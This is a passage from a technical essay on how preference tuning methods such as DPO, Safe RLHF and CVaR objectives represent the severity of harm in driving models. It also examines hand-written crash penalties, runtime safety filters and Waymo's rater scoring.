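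However, the simulated raters answered more reliably or more quickly when the difference in value was larger, while real raters respond to how obvious a difference is. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of one answer with a glaring spelling mistake and another with dangerous medical advice. Raters would reject both almost every time, so both get the same gap in estimated value. A needless swerve on an empty road is as easy to spot as a crash, and raters would probably reject it just as fast, so response times would do little to separate the two.

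### How DPO weights a pair

DPO never computes these scores separately, but its gradient shows how hard each pair pulls on the model. Write $\Delta$ for $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$, the amount by which tuning has already favoured the preferred behaviour. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{d\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is the weight that Rafailov and colleagues identify in the gradient. It starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the model comes to favour the rejected behaviour, and falls to about 0.05 once $\beta\Delta$ reaches 3. The weight doesn't depend on harm, so a pair with a fatal collision and a pair with a jerky stop start with the same weight. If the model learns to favour the preferred behaviour in the collision pair ($\beta\Delta = 3$) but not in the jerky-stop pair ($\beta\Delta = 0$), the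 jerky-stop pair gets about ten times the weight. A pair's effect on the network's parameters also depends on how sensitive the two probabilities are to those parameters, but that sensitivity doesn't depend on harm either.

This is partly reasonable, because a pair that the model already gets right needs less attention. But when pairs compete, the number of pairs of each kind determines the result. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) trained a driving model on 51,124 rankings from a simulator, of which 40.2% concerned turns and 3.1% pedestrians. Each ranking listed the rejected actions in order of risk, and the training used a higher $\beta$ in critical scenes, which strengthens a ranking's initial pull on the model. But turn and pedestrian rankings had the same $\beta$, so the turn rankings together began with about 13 times the pull of the pedestrian rankings.

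*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can make a model's average outcome worse than before tuning, even when the data are unlimited and every preference reflects the true values. When a model cannot satisfy every preference at once, DPO weights each kind of comparison by its frequency. The paper's example has three actions and a model with one adjustable parameter. Translated to driving, the best action is to slow early, the second best is to brake late, and the worst is not to brake. The parameter can make late braking more likely only by making early slowing less likely. If nearly all the data compare late braking with not braking, DPO raises the probability of late braking and lowers that of early slowing, which makes the average outcome worse.

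A real network has billions of parameters and far more room to fit all the comparisons at once. Still, the worst outcomes in driving are the rarest, so the data would tend to contain the fewest comparisons about the outcomes that matter most.

Training can also discard information about severity that developers have measured. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes iterative DPO as scoring a set of candidate trajectories with a reward model, then treating the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The loss uses only that order, so a scene in which the two trajectories scored 0.95 and 0.90 counts as much as one in which they scored 0.95 and 0. The model may also learn little about judgement from pairs like the second. Yang and colleagues warn that tuning may bring only limited gains if the compared trajectories don't show real trade-offs, such as comfort against safety.

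In some pairs, raters prefer the less safe trajectory, for example because it is smoother, even though it passes closer to a parked car. In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026), Liu and Yan call these conflict pairs and show that standard DPO treats them like any other pair. For small updates, conflict pairs tend to worsen the model's performance on the safety criterion, while matching pairs, in which raters prefer the safer trajectory, tend to improve it. The net effect depends on the balance between them. When a large majority of pairs match, they can therefore hide the harm from conflict pairs, but a change in the mix of scenes can expose it.

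### What tuning leaves behind

Suppose now that the scores are right and training reaches its ideal solution, which scales each behaviour's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. For a safe action $s$ and an unsafe action $u$ in the same scene, this gives

$$\frac{\pi(u)}{\pi(s)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)} \times e^{-\text{gap}/\beta}$$

If the safe action already has most of the probability, tuning multiplies the probability of the unsafe action by about $e^{-\text{gap}/\beta}$. This factor is never zero, but it is much smaller when $\beta$ is small. The table uses the gaps from the driving example.

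| $\beta$ | Factor for a collision (gap 4.60) | Factor for a jerky ride (gap 2.94) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 19 |
| 0.35 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 0.1 | 1 in $9 \times 10^{19}$ | 1 in $6 \times 10^{12}$ |

Suppose an unsafe action had a probability of one in 1,000 before tuning, in a situation that comes up once a mile. The tuned policy would still choose it about ten times in a million miles with $\beta$ at 1, but effectively never with $\beta$ at 0.1. Whitfill and Slocum used 0.1 in their main runs, and *Causal Scene Narration* used values from 0.12 to 0.35. At such settings, a nonzero probability alone is a weak objection to preference tuning.

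The formula also casts doubt on raising $\beta$ in dangerous scenes. *Causal Scene Narration* did this to sharpen the model's preferences there, and a higher $\beta$ does give each pair a larger gradient at first. But it also holds the policy closer to the reference, so the ideal solution keeps more probability on the unsafe action. Which effect is larger depends on how close training gets to that solution.

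A small $\beta$ also magnifies wrong scores as much as right ones. If the learned scores put an unsafe action one point ahead of a safe one, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of choosing it over the safe one by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. No network will match the figures in the table exactly, and the policy will encounter a scene where the scores are wrong long before an error of one in $10^{19}$ matters.

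Many planners don't sample and instead take the trajectory they rank highest. Raheja and Pochhi show that the ideal policy would do the same if there were no penalty for drifting. Such a planner never picks an unsafe trajectory by chance, but if it ranks one first in some scene, the car will take it every time that scene recurs. For these planners, the residual probability is irrelevant, and the ranking must be right in every dangerous scene.

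### When order is enough

This suggests a strong reply to the whole argument, which is that preferring not to crash doesn't require knowing how bad a crash would be. If a safe trajectory is always available and the model always ranks it first, training only has to teach the model the order of trajectories within each scene.

Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this holds in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (2021). They note that misclassifying a stop sign is worse than misclassifying a postbox, although ordinary training counts each as one error. If some available model gives the right answer on every training example, a learner that has only comparisons within each example can do as well as one that knows the stakes. Otherwise, the learner has to choose which examples to get wrong, and comparisons within single examples can leave it far from the best choice, however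 many it collects.

Even a large driving model may not be flexible enough to be right everywhere. Training can reach only some models, and the penalty for drifting from the reference policy is meant to narrow that set further. The sensors impose a limit too. If a plastic bag and a crouching child look alike to the camera, the model cannot brake hard for the child and also drive on past the bag.

Uncertainty of this kind makes severity matter even within one scene. Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist or wait behind. Score a clean pass as 1, waiting as 0 and a collision as $-C$, and let the chance of a collision be $p$ = 1 in 10,000. The expected value of overtaking is

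$$(1-p) - pC$$

which is positive only if $C$ is below 9,999. If $C$ is 100, overtaking is worth 0.99 and the car should go. If $C$ is a million, overtaking is worth about −99 and the car should wait. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. Skalse and colleagues reach the general conclusion that noiseless comparisons of outcomes are insufficient for finding the best policy when actions have uncertain results.

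In this example, comparing outcomes could even favour the wrong action. Of every 10,000 clips of overtaking, 9,999 show a clean pass that beats waiting. Raters who judge only what happens would prefer overtaking 99.99% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices would score overtaking far above waiting, whatever the value of $C$. Raters who recognise a risky pass would do better, but they would be judging the manoeuvre's danger as well as its result.

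### Comparing gambles and comparing scenes

Raters can judge the gamble directly if someone tells them the odds. A rater who would rather wait than accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the cyclist reveals that $C$ is above 9,999. If the same rater would accept 1 in 10 million, $C$ is below about 10 million. Further questions narrow the range. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical method of measuring utility. Skalse and colleagues prove that a full set of such choices determines the relative sizes of the rewards, leaving open only the overall scale and details that don't affect which complete trajectory is better. Simple comparisons between two options can therefore show severity if the options include risk.

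Bhatia and colleagues propose another kind of comparison, which spans several scenes. A person might judge, for example, whether it is better to get the stop sign right and the postbox wrong or the other way round, whereas in an ordinary comparison they judge which of two decisions is better in one scene. With $k$ scenes in each comparison, the extra error from not knowing the stakes shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, and Bhatia and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

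Their algorithm first finds the worst mistake. People then judge how many repetitions of each other mistake would be as bad as a given number of the worst one. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so about $\log_2 k$ rounds suffice. In driving, people would judge how many jerky stops are as bad as one collision. If the true answer is a million, $k$ must also be about a million for the estimate to distinguish a jerky stop from no harm. That takes only about 19 rounds, but the questions are strange, and people may not have stable answers. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that questions involving larger numbers are harder for people and may produce biased replies. They also assume that harms add up, so that enough jerky stops must outweigh a death.

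Crash records can supply comparisons across scenes without asking people to judge them. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026), Li, Zhong and colleagues paired different moments in the same near-crash, dangerous events with ordinary ones, and real situations with versions altered according to physics. They labelled the more dangerous item in each pair, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs, and tested it on the 100-car and SHRP 2 recordings. The model gave earlier and more precise collision warnings than standard measures such as time to collision.

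They argue that order is enough for this purpose. That is largely true for a warning, because the alarm sounds above some threshold, which an engineer can set by counting false alarms. A planner that weighs risk against progress also needs estimates of how much overtaking would raise the chance of a collision and how bad the collision would be. The training pairs rank moments by how close they are to a collision, but don't distinguish a collision that scrapes a bumper from one that kills a pedestrian. Even so, the work shows that comparisons about danger need not come from people, and that comparisons between scenes are practical to collect.

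### Putting numbers on deaths

The remaining option is to ask labellers for magnitudes directly, as Whitfill and Slocum did. Their labellers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time in a small check, and did not have to pay the amounts they stated. The researchers cite evidence that people's stated and actual willingness to pay are not very different, but this may not hold for deaths. Their method also assumes that a dollar is worth the same at every price, which is plausible when people value a better chat answer but fails when they value their own lives, because they cannot pay more than they have. Rich labellers can also offer more than poor ones to save a pedestrian, but that should not make the pedestrian's life count for more.

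Graded labels avoid putting a monetary value on outcomes, but they still don't establish how much worse one outcome is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes datasets in which raters also mark how strong a preference is, and notes that no one has a principled way to decide whether a strong preference should count two or three times as much as a weak one. It proposes learning the boundaries between levels from the data, and the resulting models predicted the level to within one step about 85% of the time. In driving, the uncertainty is much larger than the difference between two and three, because the top level would have to cover both a frightening near miss and a fatal crash. A scale from 0 to 10, such as the one Waymo's labellers used, has the same limit.

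Even if labellers gave accurate magnitudes, a single extreme label could dominate training. In a set of 1,000 labels, 999 might be ordinary preferences with a value of 1 and one a fatal collision with a value of a million. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's values by their standard deviation, here about 32,000, which reduces the ordinary preferences to 0.00003 each and the collision to about 32. Because the loss squares its errors, the collision supplies almost all of the loss at the start of training, whereas in ordinal data it would count as only one label in a thousand. If the labeller meant 100,000 or misread the scene, that mistake would dominate too.

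Developers can reduce this problem by capping the largest values, but outcomes above the cap then get the same label even if they differ in severity, which the labels were meant to record. Developers can also avoid asking raters about deaths and decide themselves how heavily to weigh a collision, using a penalty, a constraint or an objective focused on the worst outcomes.

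## Methods that build severity into training

A developer who believes that a collision is a million times worse than a jerky stop can write that number into the training objective. Researchers trained driving models this way long before they applied preference tuning to them, using a formula that awards points for progress and comfort and deducts points for a crash. The theorem about ordinal data doesn't apply, because nobody has to infer the number from comparisons. But the developer still has to pick a sensible number, and published research suggests this is harder than it looks.

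### Hand-written penalties

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from research on reinforcement learning for driving, most of it done in simulators. For nine of them, they could estimate the total score for reaching the destination, for crashing halfway, and for never moving. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing game, where crashes injure no one. Another, published with the CARLA simulator, gives a point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Under this function, a car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip earns about 500 points, while a parked car earns none.

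The other two reward functions put the three drives in the right order, so the researchers worked out how much crashing each would tolerate. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the total score of a drive. Rearranged, this gives the number of successful trips per crash at which the reward function is indifferent:

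$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

One of the two reward functions was for crossing a junction. It deducts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. A four-second crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1. Compared with waiting, a successful crossing gains 1.8 points and a crash loses 9.1, so about five successful crossings offset one crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, a car that crashed every 0.11 km would score about as well as one that always waited.

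The stricter of the two reward functions has an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues compared this with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 and found that the reward function would allow 2,000 times their crash rate, which implies that these drivers travel about 2,000 km per collision. Matching their standard at the junction would require a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. Matching that of sober teenagers, whose risk is 37 times lower, would require about 6.7 million.

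Eight research teams explained how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. This helps explain why the penalties were so small, because a car that crashes constantly at the start of training may learn never to move if the penalty is large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or raising the penalty as the driving improves. Preference tuning normally starts from a competent policy, so its developers have less reason to keep the penalty low.

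Developers can also take severity weights from an outside source. Knox and colleagues propose scoring everything in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. On that scale, a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone costs $1.16. Labellers then don't each have to price a death, though this leaves open how to price a passenger's fear or a broken traffic law. The NAVSIM benchmark avoids the weighting problem by multiplying the rest of its score by a collision-avoidance term.

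### The same test for a learned reward

The indifference calculation also works on a reward model fitted to preferences, and Knox and colleagues recommend it as a partial check. Adding a constant to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the ratio unchanged, so it doesn't matter that Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero.

Suppose raters prefer a completed trip to a crash 99% of the time, and prefer it to a car that never leaves 95% of the time. The score gaps are 4.60 and 2.94, as in the earlier example of the collision and the jerky ride. The ratio is then

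$$\frac{4.60 - 2.94}{2.94} = 0.56$$

successful trips per crash. Although these raters nearly always reject the crash, the fitted reward would favour driving over staying parked unless the car crashed on more than 64% of its trips.

The test needs care when a developer adds up a reward model's scores for clips of a few seconds. Adding a constant to every clip's score then changes the result, because a drive that ends in a crash contains fewer clips than a completed one. Passing is also weak evidence about scenes other than the three used in the test. But the test takes little effort, and a reward model that fails it is clearly unfit for determining how much risk a car should take.

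### A separate score for harm

Another approach keeps helpfulness and harm separate and limits harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this for a chat model in *Safe RLHF*. Their labellers ranked the answers to each prompt separately by helpfulness and harmfulness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. The researchers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmfulness rankings and safety marks. The safety marks set the zero point of the cost scale, so a positive cost means unsafe and a negative cost means safe.

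The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise calls the problem hard to solve with neural networks, because the limit would cover every possible response. Both works limit the average cost instead. In Safe RLHF the problem becomes

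$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where $c$ is the cost and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Write $J_R$ for the average reward and $J_C$ for the left-hand side of the limit. The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight $\lambda$ changes during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

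Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. While the average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and training gives more weight to reducing harm. Once the cost is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness again. Developers therefore don't have to choose the relative weight of harm and helpfulness in advance.

All the evidence for this comes from text. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by crowdworkers, and the answers also became more helpful. Seven versions with a fixed penalty weight, from 0.01 to 100, all balanced helpfulness and safety less well. Labellers also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67%) than when they gave one overall verdict (62%). Separate ratings would probably help in driving too, since a rater could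 score a smooth trajectory that passes too close to a cyclist high for comfort and low for safety.

Because the limit applies to average cost, many safe answers can offset a very harmful one. Ninety-nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 99 average zero, which satisfies a limit of zero, so a long run of safe driving could offset a crash. A larger $d$ reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The costs are also an unreliable guide to severity because they come from rankings and safe-or-unsafe labels. Training for SafeVLA, a robot model, also limits average cost, so it has the same offsetting problem.

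Later work strengthens the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds one. This lets a developer state a level of confidence in the model as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee that the next answer will meet the limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that limiting the average cost is often inadequate when rare, high costs matter. It compares the full distribution of costs with that of the reference policy and trains the tuned model to make high costs less likely. This standard is only as good as the reference policy. If the imitation-trained reference policy brakes too late for cyclists at dusk, a tuned policy that brakes just as late still meets the standard.

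### When a safe answer scores as unsafe

A limit on cost is only useful if the cost model can tell safe from unsafe. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, constructed a case in which the cost model from Safe RLHF gets this wrong. Two answers are both safe, but labellers always rank one of them as slightly more harmful. Let $C_1$ be the cost of the safer answer and $C_2$ the cost of the other. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ safety marks, the part of the loss that involves $C_2$ is

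$$-N\log\sigma(C_2 - C_1) - K\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

The comparisons push $C_2$ above $C_1$, and the safety marks push it below zero. The number of comparisons grows faster than the number of marks, because $K$ answers form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs but have only $K$ marks. Five answers give ten comparisons and five marks. If $C_1$ is −0.9, the two pressures then balance at about $C_2 = 0.1$, so the second answer has a positive cost and counts as unsafe, although every labeller marked it safe.

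A trajectory that passes a parked van with 1.4 metres of clearance might score as unsafe only because raters kept comparing it with one that leaves 1.6 metres. Training would then discourage a good manoeuvre, and the car could brake or swerve for no visible reason, endangering whoever is behind it.

The example depends on holding $C_1$ at −0.9. If training can lower both costs together, for instance to −10 and −5, the ranking and the safety marks no longer conflict. The calculation also treats every pair among the five answers as if it compared the same two answers. The example shows how the mistake can arise, but it does not establish the paper's stronger claim that the flaw is built into pairwise ranking.

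A cost model can do well on familiar material and badly elsewhere. Dai and colleagues measured the accuracy of the Safe RLHF cost model at about 86% on data like those they trained it on. Pandit and colleagues later ran it on XSTest, a set of prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words. On answers from two chat models, it scored 0.07 and 0.32, while human judgement scored 0.89 and 0.92. One answer it marked as unsafe told a novelist to call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues think the model reacts to keywords.

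Their own cost model drops the comparisons and learns from safe and unsafe marks alone. They also replace the changing weight with a fixed one that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\theta),\,0\big)$$

The best solution provably exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if the weight $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative; if they can be, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large. With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 1,000. In practice the researchers used a moderate value, because a weight of 30 already kept every test answer within the safe region but made many of them much less helpful.

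Human reviewers compared the resulting chat model with the Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts, and the new model won about 59% of the comparisons on harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. For driving, though, the method fixes one problem but introduces another, because safe-or-unsafe labels don't capture degrees of harm, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. They also state that their objective enforces safety on average, not for each answer.

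### Objectives for the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a standard measure in finance for losses that an average hides. It is the average loss across the worst outcomes, where the user chooses what share counts as the worst. For example, suppose two cars each make 1,000 trips. The first gives a slightly rough ride every time, with a loss of 1 per trip. The second gives 999 perfect rides and has one crash, with a loss of 1,000, so both cars average a loss of 1 per trip.

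| | Rough ride every time | One crash in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of trips | 1 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% of trips | 1 | 1,000 |

A limit on the average treats the two cars alike, while a limit on CVaR can reject the second. However, the CVaR limit depends on the cost recorded for the crash. If the crash had been recorded at a cost of 5, the second car's worst 1% would average 0.5, and that car would look better than the first.

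Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, brought tail risk into preference tuning. They built on a method that treats tuning as a game between two policies, each trained to produce answers that a judge prefers to the other's. The usual aim is to maximize the average win rate. In a risk-sensitive preference game, each policy gives extra weight to the opposing answers against which it does worst. The researchers tried two risk measures, CVaR and entropic risk, which weights bad results exponentially.

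Their experiments also used text. They compared chat models with eight other models of varying quality. A chat model won a comparison only if a language model preferred its answer and a cost model rated that answer safer. The table shows how often four versions won on the worst 12.5% of prompts in each group. In the conflict group, the more helpful answer was the less safe one.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Conflict | Low severity | Highest severity |
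|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.1% | 33.8% | 50.8% | 57.2% |
| Entropic risk, best setting | 37.1% | 40.3% | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8% | 37.2% | 49.4% | 56.5% |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8% | 34.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% |

The gains are large on random prompts but nearly disappear on the prompts with the most severe potential harm, where both CVaR versions did slightly worse than ordinary training. Entropic risk did 3.7 points better on those prompts, but each figure has a standard deviation of about 5, and a weaker setting of entropic risk scored only 54.8%. With 100 samples per test, the worst 12.5% is about a dozen cases. The safety ratings came from a cost model by the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF, and the group's earlier model had trouble with XSTest.

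This kind of tail also differs from the kind that matters on a road. The risk measure works on the chance of winning a comparison, which can't fall below zero. A rude answer and a lethal one can both have a chance near zero, so they look equally bad. The method is useful for making a model more consistent across comparisons, but it can't recover information about severity that is missing from them. To account for severity, a developer would have to apply CVaR to measured harm, such as impact speed in a simulator.

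Even then the tail would be hard to estimate. Horwitz and colleagues derive an error bound under which the number of samples needed grows with $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the share of outcomes that counts as the tail. Going from the worst 12.5% to the worst one in a million would multiply that number by about 16 billion. This is an upper bound, and far fewer samples may be enough, but random sampling is clearly a poor way to learn about fatal crashes.

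### Filters that override the policy

All the methods so far change what a model tends to do, but a developer can also check each action just before it happens. Pandit and colleagues do a simple version of this with their chat model. The model drafts ten answers, and a program picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for cost above a limit. If at least one draft is within the limit and the penalty is large enough, the chosen answer can exceed the limit only slightly. A planner that proposes several trajectories could use the same rule. This bound applies to each choice, but only to cost as the cost model measures it.

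Control engineers have a version that relies on physics instead of a learned cost. A runtime safety filter sits between the policy and the controls, and *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) describes it as making the smallest change to a command that keeps the system within known constraints. One common type uses a control barrier function $b(x)$, which is positive when the state $x$ is safe and zero at the edge of danger. In a simple form, the filter picks the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies

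$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\kappa\, b(x)$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Far from danger, $b$ is large and the policy can do almost anything. Near the edge, $b$ may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

For a car approaching a stationary object, $b$ could be the distance to the object minus the stopping distance. At 15 metres per second, with brakes that can slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is 18.75 metres. An object 20 metres away leaves a margin of 1.25 metres, so the filter makes the car brake hard and it stops in time, regardless of the policy's preferences or any mistakes in its reward model.

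Filters can offer a guarantee for each action, which none of the training methods does, and the evidence for them comes from physical control. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested different filters on policies known to be unsafe, at junctions and roundabouts. Only the filters that always kept a backup manoeuvre available avoided every collision, both on the map where the policies had trained and on a new one. However, connected vehicles can share their positions, while an ordinary car has to detect cyclists and pedestrians with its own sensors.

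*Policy Library CBF* (2026) checks several fallback manoeuvres in parallel by predicting where each would lead over a short period. It ran on a wheeled rover among pedestrians, on a small drone among virtual obstacles, and in simulations that included changes in road grip. Its safety proof holds if someone has certified the fallback manoeuvres. Certifying them is easier for a rover that can stop anywhere than for a car in a live lane.

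A strict safety filter makes the car slow and hesitant, while a permissive one leaves little room for error. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), the filter becomes stricter when the policy is less confident. In preliminary tests on small racing cars, it matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in conditions it was designed for, and the safety of the most conservative fixed filter in other conditions. The approach depends on the policy being less confident in situations it handles badly, because the filter would stay permissive if the policy confidently overlooked a pedestrian.

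All of this assumes accurate perception. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a filter needs: an up-to-date estimate of the situation with justified error bounds, a correction that is physically possible, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. If the measured distance in the braking example is half a second old, the car is 7.5 metres closer to the object than the filter assumes. It hits the object at about 19 miles an hour, even though the filter calculated a safe stop. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* points out more generally that a barrier function does not establish whether the state estimate is valid.

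The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) sharply reduced a vision-language-action robot model's collisions with stationary obstacles. It took about 49 milliseconds per step, of which only 11 went on calculating the safe command. The rest went on detecting objects, measuring their distance and identifying the one the robot was supposed to touch. *Physical AI* warns that if a filter shares its cameras or computer with the policy, a single fault can disable both. A filter also enforces only the constraints that someone has written down. A stopping distance is easy to specify, but a considerate speed for passing a school gate is much harder, so the car still depends on its training for that.

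### Harm that the data do not contain

Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in a million trips and the training data cover 100,000 trips. The chance that the data contain no example of it is about 90%. If they contain none, a collision penalty of 10 and one of 10 million lead to the same training run, since neither ever applies. The average cost and the CVaR are also the same however deadly the missing event would have been. A cost model can still score the event, but only by extrapolating from milder cases.

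Developers of chat models fill such gaps by inventing harmful cases. From the second round onwards, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack their Safe RLHF model and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. This is inexpensive and hurts nobody, and developers of driving systems can similarly simulate crashes. But developers can invent only the cases they think of. Pandit and colleagues tried the Safe RLHF model on 120 of their own attack prompts, and their cost model rated 98 of its answers unsafe. On Dai and colleagues' test prompts, crowdworkers had found about one harmful answer in 40. Different judges and deliberately hostile prompts explain some of that difference, but probably not all.

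A safety filter depends less on records of past crashes, because it can calculate stopping distance from speed and grip. But the detector that identifies obstacles for the filter learned from recorded scenes. If none of those scenes showed an overturned lorry, the detector may mistake the lorry's pale roof for open sky, and the filter will not brake for it.

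## What human raters can judge about driving

Methods that build severity into training need a source for it, and human judgement is the obvious one. Waymo has published the ratings and scoring rules for WOD-E2E, its dataset of rare driving situations, so readers can work out how much severity those ratings can represent.

The dataset has 4,021 recorded 20-second segments showing situations such as a cyclist losing control, an animal on the road or an emergency vehicle blocking the way. Xu, Lin and colleagues found that such situations make up less than 0.03% of driving by mileage, but Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a 2025 competition that used the dataset, gives 0.003%. Waymo has released ratings for 479 validation segments and keeps those for 1,505 test segments private to score competition entries. The other 2,037 segments are for ordinary training and have no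 ratings.

### How raters score a trajectory

A labeller watches a whole segment and marks the moment when the hazard becomes visible and the recorded car begins to respond. A prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories that the car could follow from there, and software selects a varied set of them, usually fewer than 12. The rater then chooses three, at least one of which must be good driving. The other two should show different and possibly worse behaviour.

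Each trajectory starts with 10 points, and the rater deducts points for faults.

| Fault | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Collision, near miss or other unsafe condition | 2 |
| Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reacting too late | 2 |
| Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Inefficiency, such as hesitation or a needless lane change | 1 |

Deductions add up, and raters may take off extra points when a trajectory has several faults. The best of the three trajectories always scores at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

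Read literally, these rules give 8 points to a trajectory whose only fault is a collision, the same score as a safe trajectory that brakes needlessly and then hesitates. Raters probably don't apply the rules so literally. A collision often also involves a late reaction or a broken law, which allows extra deductions, and a threshold of 6 for safe driving would make little sense if crashes scored 8. But even a rater who gives a fatal crash 0 deducts only ten times as many points as for braking needlessly once.

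### From three ratings to a score for any plan

A model's plan will rarely match any of the three rated trajectories exactly, so Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) estimates a new plan's rating from its distance to the rated ones.

1. Measure how far the plan is from each rated trajectory after 3 seconds and after 5 seconds, both along the road and across it.
2. Divide each distance by a tolerance. For a car that starts at 11 metres per second (25 miles an hour) or more, the tolerances after 3 seconds are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it. After 5 seconds they are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. They shrink at lower speeds, to half these values at walking pace. The tolerances mark out a rectangle around the rated trajectory, called a trust region.
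3. Give a plan inside the trust region the rated trajectory's full score. Outside it, the score decays. If $s$ is the rating and $d$ is the larger of the two ratios from step 2, the plan gets

$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max(d-1,\;0)}$$

4. Take the highest result among the three rated trajectories, average the results for 3 and 5 seconds, and raise anything below 4 to 4.

The score decays so steeply that a plan at twice the tolerance would keep only 10% of the rating if there were no minimum score of 4. Even when the nearby trajectory has a perfect rating, a plan falls to that minimum at 1.4 times the tolerance, which is 1.4 metres to one side after 3 seconds.

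Suppose a car is travelling at 11 metres per second when a pedestrian steps into the road 20 metres ahead. The best-rated trajectory brakes at once, stops after 18 metres and gets 10 points. The other two stop even sooner and lose a point or two for braking too hard. A model might produce any of these plans:

| Plan | Outcome | After 3 s | After 5 s | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake a little too gently and stop after 21.5 metres | Hits the pedestrian at about 6.5 mph | 10 | 10 | 10 |
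| Don't brake | Hits the pedestrian at 25 mph | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 4 |
| Brake and pull into an empty lay-by, 3 metres to the right | Nobody is hurt | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4 |

Pulling into the lay-by is safe but unusual, and it scores the same as driving into the pedestrian at full speed. Braking too gently causes a collision but still gets full marks, because the car never gets more than 3.5 metres past the best trajectory. Waymo made the tolerance along the road this wide because depth estimates from cameras are imprecise.

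Both results come from how RFS scores plans, not from the raters' judgment. RFS measures a plan's distance from other plans and does not account for the pedestrian's position. Anyone who saw the three plans would immediately rank them correctly.

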